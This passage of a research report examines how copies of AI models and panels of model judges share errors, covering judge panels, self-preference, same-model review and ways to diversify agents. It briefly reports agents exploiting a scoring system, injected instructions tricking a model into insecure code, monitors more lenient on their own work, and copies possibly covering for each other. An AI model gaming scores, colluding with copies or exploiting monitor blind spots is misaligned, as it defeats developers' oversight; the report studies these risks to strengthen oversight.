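The result holds only for situations like those in the tests. A copy that has worked on a project for days, with a long context full of other agents' messages, may behave differently. Even a failure rate of 0.03 percent would mean up to 300 failures in a million sessions.

Correcting a fault is also easier. A developer can train the model once and start every new session from the corrected weights, whereas a manager who discovers that 1,000 researchers misunderstand a statistical method has to retrain all of them, and some won't listen. Correcting a fault that is easy to measure can take little data, as with the 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 put together for the early version of Opus 4.8.

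Every copy also gets the side effects. In the experiment on ten alignment failures, the best method for each problem reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of the ten cases. All the methods passed the check for lost abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. One such drop could be chance, but drops in all ten cases suggest a real loss of ability.

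Shared biases do the least damage when a reliable test exists. The nine copies without assigned directions concentrated on a few approaches and still recovered nearly three times as much of the performance gap as the human researchers did. Their shared preferences made them overlook better methods, but as long as the scoring was sound, a failed method would still score badly. A reliable test has to be outside the agents' control and measure what the developer cares about. The agents that exploited the scoring system show how hard this is to guarantee, even for a problem that researchers had chosen because it was easy to score.

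## Using panels of models to check other models

Developers can't test an essay or a piece of medical advice by running it, as they can a program. For a long time, automatic scoring of such texts meant counting the words they shared with a reference text written by a person. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) points out that this misses meaning, so a good paraphrase can score badly. Developers now usually ask another model to judge the text, which is much cheaper and faster than using human graders. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) lists the main uses of these models, which are grading benchmarks, filtering training data, supplying the rewards that training tries to increase, and monitoring deployed models.

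A single model acting as a judge has biases, such as favoring long answers or whichever answer comes first. A panel is meant to even these out by having several models grade the same output, then taking a majority vote or averaging their scores. In some systems the judges debate before they vote, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes.

Panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported that a panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge across six datasets. The panel also showed less bias toward its members' own families and cost less than a seventh as much. But a panel can beat a particular large judge without beating its own best member, and the result doesn't show how much each extra judge adds.

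### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli measured both with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for effective votes, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. In Kohli's simulation, nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes would have reached about 94 percent. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

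All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. They all chose the same wrong label on 29 of the 51 and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 percent of the time. If errors were independent, this figure would have been above 99.9 percent, so a developer who assumed independence would see no reason to check a unanimous verdict.

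Changing how the votes were combined hardly helped. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised accuracy from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Another method estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without knowing the right answers. It lowered accuracy to 70.7 percent, probably because it counts shared errors as evidence of reliability. Across all four datasets, the best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters. New prompts and a higher temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

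Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct labels to identify that judge. The average judge was right on about 67.5 percent of the pairs. A developer who has no labels and would otherwise pick a judge at random therefore gains about 4.5 percentage points on average by using the panel, though five judges would provide most of that gain.

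### Human panels, contested labels and newer judges

Kohli estimates that ten people would have had 5.8 effective votes on the same pairs, and between 4.0 and 4.8 on two similar datasets. Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels for each pair from the pool of 100. The people had an advantage because human labels defined the right answer. Carelessness also raises the human figure, because random slips make errors less correlated without making anyone a better judge. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that people's errors on this task really are less alike than the models'.

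Many of the labels were contested. At least 80 percent of the people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, partly because Kohli chose many pairs that had divided them. If 55 people choose one label and 45 choose another, nine judges that pick the second are counted as making the same error, although their answer is defensible. On the 179 clearer pairs, the effective number of votes rose to 2.67, so contested labels explain only a small part of the problem. The other limits are harder to assess. The items were only a sentence or two long, and several of the judges are now old models.

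Newer judges also tend to make the same mistakes as each other when they grade longer texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had models grade essays, chatbot replies and dialogues against written criteria. One judge was Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of grades and writes no text. The others included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reason before they answer. Rao and Callison-Burch selected the 84 wrong rating-scale grades that Jev was most confident in. The language models gave the same wrong grade as Jev in 96 percent of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50 percent expected from how often they gave that grade elsewhere. Taking the median grade of several judges was never reliably better than using the most accurate judge alone.

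Human raters had also disagreed about most of these cases. For most criteria, the judges read the researchers' wording instead of the instructions the raters had received. If the raters followed a convention that this wording didn't mention, every judge would miss it. A clearer rubric might then correct more errors than another judge would.

### Judges that resemble the model they grade

A judge can share errors with the model it grades as well as with other judges. To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised CAPA, the similarity scale mentioned earlier. It starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer to a multiple-choice question:

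sum over all options of p₁(option) × p₂(option)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the two models assign to an option. The average over all questions is the observed agreement, O.

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the next step is to calculate how much agreement their accuracy alone would produce. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option, and every question has k options, this expected agreement is

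E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The second term assumes that mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. CAPA is the agreement beyond E, as a share of the most there could be:

CAPA = (O − E)/(1 − E)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, with full confidence, and get the same 20 percent wrong. E is then about 0.65. If they always choose the same wrong option, O and CAPA are both 1. If they always choose different wrong options, O is 0.8 and CAPA is 0.42. An older measure based only on whether each model was right would give 1 in both cases.

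Goel and colleagues then had nine judges grade written answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, partly because those models were also more accurate. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 percent of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51 percent.

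This can happen without favoritism, because a judge that has to rely on its own knowledge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. Excluding a judge from grading its own work, as many leaderboards do, therefore leaves much of the problem in place.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend. Zinner's later analysis, described above, adjusted for difficulty in more detail and found almost no correlation left between typical pairs. The two analyses disagree about why models fail together, but under either explanation, a developer who relies on one model to check another can miss mistakes that both make.

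Differences between models also help when one trains another. In weak-to-strong supervision, where a weaker model trains a stronger one, the student may learn facts that only its teacher knew, as well as how to use what it already knew. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above their teachers' 79.2 percent. Students gained more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers, with a correlation of −0.85. Controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity itself probably has a much smaller effect than the first figure suggests.

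### Whether judges prefer their own answers

Many studies have reported that model judges favor their own answers, but researchers disagree about why. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) summarizes the dispute. One explanation is that models recognize their own writing. Another is that they prefer text they find predictable, which their own text usually is. A third is that much of the supposed bias comes from faulty measurement.

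In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested the third explanation. They measured how strongly a judge favored its own answer when that answer was worse than a rival's. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge favored the replacement just as strongly, its preference didn't depend on who wrote the answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

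Individual results varied widely around that average. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B favored its own inferior answers 62 percent of the time, 19 percentage points more often than it favored other models' inferior answers. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers slightly more harshly than those of other models. Most of the models in this study are several years behind the best current ones, and larger models tended to show more real self-preference.

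*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses a different control and gets a less reassuring result. It compares each judge's ranking of its own medical answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than one percent of judgments. Telling the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding authorship is not much of a safeguard.

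These results are compatible. A judge that holds a mistaken medical view will prefer an answer that expresses it, whether the judge or another model wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues' control counts this as poor judgment rather than self-preference. The distinction matters little for oversight, because the wrong answer gets a good grade either way.

### A model checked by its own copy

A copy of the author shares all the knowledge that produced the author's mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim, which also works for an author and a reviewer. If each is wrong in a share p of cases, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share in which both are wrong is

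p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose p is 10 percent. If errors are independent, both models are wrong in 1 percent of cases, so the reviewer catches 90 percent of the author's mistakes. Chen's experiment, described earlier, found a correlation of 0.80 between answers from one model and 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. At these correlations, a copy of the author would catch 18 percent of the mistakes and a different model would catch 52 percent.

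A copy may do better than this in practice, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The copy's context also matters. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix software faults and then rate their own fixes. When models rated the fixes in a fresh context, they scored a working fix higher than a failed one about 99 percent of the time. The figure fell to 92 percent when the model rated the fix later in the same conversation, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response.

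The ratings of bad fixes rose most. In a related test, hidden instructions in the code had tricked the model into writing something insecure. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code in the same conversation as in a fresh one. Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more time to reason. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers can miss the problem if they test a monitor only on other models' work, where the leniency often disappears.

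Starting a new session is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested what a different model adds, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4's skill as a reviewer than from the difference between the models. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than a fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6.

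This evidence is limited. Song kept no raw output from the same-model reviews and excluded one batch of doubtful origin. Planted errors are also an easy case for a copy, because they don't come from the model's own misconceptions. A harder test would use mistakes that the model made itself and failed to notice.

Copies could also deliberately cover for each other, as in the earlier case of a hidden goal in the weights.

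### Optimizing against a panel

Developers also use judges' scores to choose among many answers or to train a model. As described earlier, both uses favor answers that the judges overrate.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 equally good answers. For each answer, all the judges share an error of typically 6 points, and each judge also makes a separate error of typically 8 points, which combine to a typical error of 10 points for one judge. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single judge will overrate the answer it scores highest by about 32 points. Averaging the scores of five judges reduces this to about 23 points, and averaging a hundred reduces it to about 20. More judges would hardly reduce it further, because almost all of the remaining error is shared.

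Afrin and Shihab, who proved the general limits described earlier, also ran an experiment with real models. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each of several hundred school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct on 44 of the 120 problems in the final test, but the answer with the highest average score was correct on only 12 of those. Choosing at random would have done much worse, since the small model solved only about 3 percent of the problems per attempt.

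Averaging the scores of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge, and the chosen answers were overrated considerably less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores was reliably better than a plain average. The experiment covered one kind of problem and one weak model, and it used the panel only to select among finished answers. Training a model against the panel could give worse results, because the model can learn to produce more of whatever the judges wrongly reward.

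### Looking for errors that nobody disputes

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of the errors that judges share. They give two models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72, and ask about each claim separately. Exactly one claim is true, so if both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The developer can detect this without knowing which claim is false.

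Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove that the models share errors on at least 6 percent of the pairs. This check misses the other four, because both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as they would if the false claim were true.

The check therefore works worst on consistent models, which are the ones developers would want to use as judges. A model with a firm misconception rarely contradicts itself, and neither do its copies. More agreement data can't expose the misconception without some assumption about which claims are true.

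Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on 15 open-weight models, which answered only yes or no. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8 and 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false, but the contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

Reading each model's internal activations with a simple classifier, instead of asking for an answer, reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. This was only because each reading was more accurate, as the errors were as correlated as before. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims both accepted fell by less than one percentage point. With a different classifier, that share rose slightly.

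Finally, they trained a detector to pick out shared errors among the claims that two models had accepted. It worked fairly well on the kind of data it was trained on and much worse on new kinds. A classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones did better, and using both models worked no better than using the stronger one alone. A developer may therefore gain more from one stronger checker than from studying how two weak ones agree.

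### What panels are good for, and how to test one

A panel's disagreements can help people find its errors, even when its unanimous verdicts are unreliable. In Kohli's test, the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and those pairs contained about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. People could have corrected about nine tenths of the errors by reviewing only those pairs, about two thirds of the total. On easier material, the judges would agree more often and people would have less to check. Reviewing only disagreements would miss the errors that all the judges share, so a developer should also have people check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

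To show that a panel's members are reasonably independent, a developer needs cases whose right answers are established outside the panel, for example by running the code, doing an experiment, or having experts examine the case themselves. The most useful measures are how often all the judges are wrong on the same case and how often a unanimous verdict is wrong. Small samples can't establish that such errors are rare. If a panel makes no mistakes in 300 unanimous verdicts, the developer can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 1 percent of such verdicts are wrong.

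The outside standard can have errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that its random mistakes look exactly like an error that all the judges share, which makes the panel seem worse than it is. A second standard whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's can correct for this, but a developer may struggle to find one. When Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families as standards, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests, where answers that one model rated highly tended to get low ratings from the other.

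The test cases also have to resemble the panel's real work. If the panel will review a model's research, the test cases should include mistakes that the model made without being prompted to. If the panel's scores will guide training, the developer should test the panel again on the trained model's outputs, since training may have taught the model to exploit the panel's errors, including ones that hardly mattered before.

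## Ways to make copies differ

Methods for varying the copies range from changing one software setting to changing the model's weights. Deeper changes usually cost more and make the agents less alike.

### Temperature and roles

Raising the temperature makes a model give rare answers more often, but its most common answers stay the most common. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 answer each of a set of open-ended requests eight times. On average, the eight answers included 4.7 distinct ones at a temperature of 0.6 and 5.6 at 1.0. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), a higher temperature led communicating agents to choose from a wider range of candidates, which helped them benefit from communication. More reasoning had the opposite effect because the agents converged on the most informative paths. The earlier evidence that temperature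 does little about shared errors came from questions with one right answer, so these results don't contradict it.

Copies can be given different roles through the instructions in their contexts, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three agents running GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A skeptic looked for contradictions, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. Their errors were still strongly correlated, especially the advocate's and the expert's. Ji then used an automated method to rewrite the role prompts. One new skeptic prompt raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points in two comparisons, but the answers to 49 of the 120 test items stayed wrong under every set of prompts.

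Prompts helped more in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026). Twelve prompts that covered different aspects of a proof's correctness produced less correlated votes and better verdicts than the best single prompt used twelve times. Merging all twelve into one long prompt worked about as well as the basic prompt. Telling a copy to check one aspect gives it different work to do, whereas telling it to be skeptical may only change how readily it rejects a claim.

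Giving copies different roles can also make each one less accurate. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged how similar stories were. The more distinct personas made less correlated errors (0.39 against 0.46) and gained more from voting, but they were less accurate individually. The two sets' votes were almost equally accurate, at 75.3 and 76.0 percent.

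### Starting points, documents and tools

Assigned directions kept Anthropic's nine agents from crowding into a few families of methods, but sometimes a single sentence is enough to make copies differ. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, had groups of 16 copies of gpt-oss-120b search a large grid for the square with the highest payoff. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a square, then saw the picks and payoffs of three neighbors. Of 7,680 first picks, 7,677 were the exact center of the grid, so 16 agents learned no more from the first round than one would have.

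He and his colleagues then added a one-sentence instruction for each agent to pick its first square at random. This raised the average payoff by 9.4 points on a scale of 100, while changing who could see whom made a difference of less than 3 points. But the agents' picks soon converged again. In later rounds, 86 percent of their picks were close to a neighbor's previous pick, compared with 54 percent for people in an earlier version of the experiment. By the end, the agents' picks were two or three squares apart on average. A standard search algorithm without a language model found the peak more often than either version of the agents.

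Giving copies different documents or tools makes them differ more than giving them different starting points, because one copy can then learn something the others don't know. In one of Ji's tests, agents that could see the full discussion were right 83.6 percent of the time, compared with 78.8 percent when Ji hid it. Changing the temperature had a smaller effect. But when a developer splits information between copies, the copies have to pool it, and most groups did this badly in Anthropic's test with scattered facts.

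### Private random numbers

Telling copies to be original doesn't work well if they all try to be original in the same way. *The Same Dice* (2026), an experiment by Artificial Wasteland, a website built by instances of Claude, tested 320 fresh instances of one Claude model in groups of forty. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, all forty in one group answered 37. Another group had to choose a number few others would choose. Most of these instances looked for a source of randomness, found the same session identifier, and did arithmetic on it, so 18 of them arrived at 60.

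Giving each instance its own private token solved the problem. The forty instances then chose 32 different numbers, about as many as forty hundred-sided dice would produce. Letting them run a command to generate a random number worked equally well.

Misaki and Akiba have the model produce its own randomness by writing a random string and then using it to make a choice. For example, the model can add up the characters' numerical codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. If the codes add up to 1,234 and there are four options, the remainder is 2, which can stand for the third option. With this method, eight answers to the open-ended requests included an average of 6.2 distinct ones. A combined score for variety and quality rose from 5.2 to 5.9, about the same score as at a temperature of 1.0. The method also works when customers can't change a model's temperature.

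Small models often get the arithmetic wrong, and Misaki and Akiba advise against using the method for questions with a single right answer. A random number can spread copies across ideas they already have, but it can't help them identify false beliefs.

### Two diverse agents and sixteen identical ones

Mixing model families changes the weights as well as the context. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared mixing models with assigning roles. They formed groups of 2 to 16 agents from three small open-weight models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) at four levels of diversity. At the lowest level, all agents had the same model and prompt. One of the middle levels varied only the roles, the other varied only the models, and the highest level varied both. At each group size, every level used the same number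 of model calls. The table gives the results for groups that voted.

| What differs | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Accuracy at that size | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% |
| Roles | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Models | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% |

Groups that debated for four rounds had similar results. Two fully diverse agents reached 67.9 percent, while 16 identical ones reached 65.5 percent with eight times as many calls.

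Yang and colleagues explain this with effective channels, their term for sources of information that don't repeat each other. Sixteen agents that reason in nearly the same way provide little more than one channel. Suppose each new channel has a chance α of supplying any piece of evidence the group still lacks. After K channels, the share still missing is on average at most

(1 − α)^K

With α = 0.5, two channels leave at most 25 percent missing and four leave about 6 percent. The formula assumes that channels find evidence independently and that every piece is equally easy to find. It therefore leaves out shared blind spots, where α would be close to zero for every member.

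The comparison of two agents with 16 is weaker evidence for diversity than it seems. The score for identical agents is an average over groups running each of the three models, including the weakest, so a developer who chose the best model might have done as well as the diverse pair. Two voters also have no majority when they disagree, and if a coin toss decides, their expected accuracy is exactly the average of their individual accuracies. Yet on school word problems, two agents running different models scored 86.5 percent without roles, while single models averaged 50.8 percent. A gap that large probably reflects which models were in the pair or how the software settled ties.

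The larger groups are better evidence for diversity, since they can correct mistakes by voting. But the study covers only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. It includes no long projects. Yang and colleagues count tools as a source of diversity but didn't vary them.

### Mixing models or resampling the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) made mixing models popular. In its method, several models answer a request and another model combines their answers into one. A mixture of open-weight models beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a system's answers to reference answers by GPT-4.

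Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, replaced the answers from the six models with six answers from the best one. The judge preferred the combined answer 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.1 percent for the mixture. On their own, the six models had scored between 25.4 and 53.1 percent, so most of the mixture's answers came from much weaker models. In the 2024 study, a mixture with an extra round of combining had scored 65.1 percent, so more computing can make up most of the difference.

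The formula for averaging estimates shows how quality and diversity trade off. If the best model has a typical error of 10 and the errors of its copies have a correlation of 0.8, the average of six copies has a typical error of 9.1. Six different models with an error correlation of 0.3 would match that result even if each had a typical error of about 14.

| Typical error of each model in the mixture | Typical error of the mixture's average |
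|---|---|
| 12 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 9.0 |
| 16 | 10.3 |

In this example, mixing helps as long as the other models' typical errors are no more than about 40 percent larger.

Li and colleagues measured the same trade-off between accuracy and diversity with about 70 mixtures of models on each of three tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the models' average accuracy went with an improvement of 2.6 to 4.7 points in the combined answer, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 points for an increase of one standard deviation in diversity.

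Combining answers from two equally accurate models didn't clearly beat combining answers from one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B each scored about 66 percent on a knowledge test. Combining six answers from Llama gave 71.3 percent, three from each gave 70.7, and six from Qwen gave 69.0. But when Li and colleagues had already combined 30 answers from Qwen, adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding a model that was 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5. A second model may therefore help most once further answers from the first add little variety, provided the two models are about equally accurate.

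Different models still share many failures. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems, and the correlations between their results ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65.

### Training copies apart

A developer can also start from one model and train several versions of it differently. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B and a version of it specialized for mathematics. The specialized version scored 69.6 percent on competition mathematics, against 53.8 for the general model, but it did worse on general knowledge (54.4 percent against 66.2) and on reasoning about code (27.9 against 36.3). Such a pair is useful if something can send each question to the right model, but a plain vote would often count answers from the model less suited to the question. Training versions that differ only in their random seed is less promising, since much of the error correlation remained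 between the two seeds in the experiment described earlier.

Copies that keep their own notes build up different histories, although their weights stay the same. If each copy kept training on its own work, its weights would change too. The developer would then have to test many models for safety instead of one, and correcting one would no longer correct the others.

Some of the sameness comes from training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. In all 15 usable pairs, the tuned version chose numbers less evenly. Misaki and Akiba describe several methods from 2025 that are meant to restore variety at this stage. DARLING adds a learned measure of diversity to the reward used in training. DivPO trains a model to prefer answers that are rare and good. Another method changes how strongly training rewards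 varied output without loosening the limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

All these methods aim to preserve quality, but how far they can depends on whether good alternatives exist. Suppose a model gives an answer of quality 9 in 80 percent of cases and one of four answers of quality 7 in the rest, for an average of 8.6. If training makes all five equally likely, the average falls to 7.4. If the four alternatives are also of quality 9, the average stays at 9 however often the model gives each answer. When a question has only one right answer, moving probability away from it lowers accuracy.

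### When agents should share their results

Agents that share everything from the start may all follow an early result that happens to look good, as in Zollman's network model, while agents that never share repeat each other's failures. Park and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by setting rules for teams of identical agents. Each agent had to declare an approach that no other agent had claimed and post its measured results to a shared log. An agent could adopt another's approach only after seeing a clearly better result, and even then it had to keep one variation of its own.

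On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed games in 8.0 percent of attempts. With five independent agents, at least one succeeded 2.2 percent of the time, and matching the team would have taken 33 independent agents. All the team's successes came from four of the 25 games. Independent agents were ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens. When five agents had to share the number of moves normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent on both games tested.

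Another of Park and colleagues' projects shows how separate starts can help a team later. Four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to build the smallest program that recognizes handwritten digits with 99.4 percent accuracy, each starting from a different design. When one found a much better design, the others adopted it within ten minutes and started improving different parts of it. Later, an agent whose version had fallen behind combined it with another agent's, which led to the team's smallest program, at 1,957 bytes. The best program from four agents working independently was 3,160 bytes, and the best known human solution was 2,461. Park and colleagues didn't test the team without its rules, so the result doesn't show how much the separate starts contributed.

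In *AutoScientists*, the agents choose their own teams. All nine run Claude Sonnet 4.6, but three propose experiments and six carry them out. They discuss the problem, form teams around different directions, criticize proposals before running them, and keep a shared list of dead ends. When a team stops making progress, the agents return to discussion and may regroup. When training a small language model, they needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65.

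Starting from an already improved version, the group then made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent made none in 100. The first of the seven was a change the single agent never proposed, but another was apparently just a new measurement of the starting version. The comparison matched only the number of experiments, and the group used more tokens.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed on four tasks, and the full system scored highest on each. On one biology task, agents with no shared records or feedback scored 0.435, compared with 0.924 for the full system. But on predicting whether drugs block a heart channel, these independent agents scored 0.853, close to the full system's 0.867 and better than all three versions that kept some of the coordination. Partial coordination may therefore sometimes be worse than none, though differences this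 small could be chance.

Agents can get stuck even when they share results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, a team whose agents communicated improved by only 1.4 percent when each agent continued its old session for another 30 proposals. Asaria and colleagues have their lead agents present results at periodic conferences, so that different approaches get some testing before all the agents see which is ahead.

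Large groups can also limit who receives each report. In *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning* (2026), agents share reports within small pods, which saves messages just as splitting 80 people into teams of eight does. The range of designs grew substantially up to 100 agents, but only a little more at 200. *The Weight of Teamwork* (2026) compared several ways for agents to communicate while searching for scientific laws, but left open whether exchanging partial results adds anything.

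### Varied wording and varied errors

Two copies can write very different explanations for the same wrong answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore defines difference according to the task. When a question has one right answer, two responses count as different only if their answers differ. When a problem can be solved in several ways, responses also count as different if they use different strategies.

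Yang and colleagues tested both assigned roles and different models on ARC, a set of school science questions. They estimated the number of effective channels from the embeddings of the agents' texts, using the same calculation as the Vendi score. In groups that voted, assigning roles raised the estimate from 1.20 to 1.35 but accuracy only from 81.3 to 81.5 percent. Using different models instead raised the estimate only to 1.25 but accuracy to 83.8 percent. The roles apparently changed the agents' wording more than their errors.

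To find out what a method changes, a developer can run groups of the same size and cost with and without it, on questions with known answers that the model often gets wrong. If the members' texts become less similar but they still fail on the same questions, the method has varied only the wording. Less overlap between errors doesn't show that the method helped, because the members may have become less accurate. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* reports that one common measure of diversity, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, was almost perfectly correlated with the models' average error rate.

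For three voters, the effect of shared errors is exact:

accuracy of the vote = 1 − 3D + 2F

Here D is the share of questions that two members both get wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and F is the share that all three get wrong. If D is 10 percent and F is 5 percent, the majority vote is right 80 percent of the time. If a new prompt lowers D to 8 percent and leaves F the same, its accuracy rises to 86 percent. If the prompt changes only the wording of the answers, D, F and the vote's accuracy stay the same.

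Developers can also choose which models to combine based on differences in how they fail. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models by how differently they seemed to produce answers, and compared them with groups of equal ability. The selected groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but most of the reported gains were small, such as 9.0 instead of 9.9 wrong answers per 100 on a broad knowledge test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, the selected groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer correct ones, because they more often failed to agree on any answer.

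### Variety and outside evidence

A group of varied agents is more likely to include one that finds the right answer, but the group still has to recognize it. Suppose at least one agent in a group of copies finds the right answer on 80 percent of problems, and the group chooses it by vote on 65 percent. In a mixed group, the figures are 90 and 67 percent, so mixing models raises the final score by only 2 points. A test that reliably identified right answers would raise the copies' score by 15 points, to 80 percent, and the mixed group's by 23, to 90 percent.

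Discussion can't replace such a test. Ji's agents all saw the same evidence, so none could supply a missing source, and their second-round arguments mostly repeated their first-round ones. Park and colleagues' teams of two did no better than two independent agents on command-line tasks, where the feedback may not have shown which partial solution was better.

Outside evidence also has limits. A proof checker doesn't share the agents' misconceptions, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses what people wanted to know. An experiment can expose a false belief that every agent holds, unless the same belief shaped its design. Human reviewers bring different training and experience, but they are slow and can miss mistakes that look convincing. If a group often produces the right answer but fails to choose it, the developer should improve the tests first. If no member produces it,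 a better test will only reject more answers, and the group needs a different model or new information.
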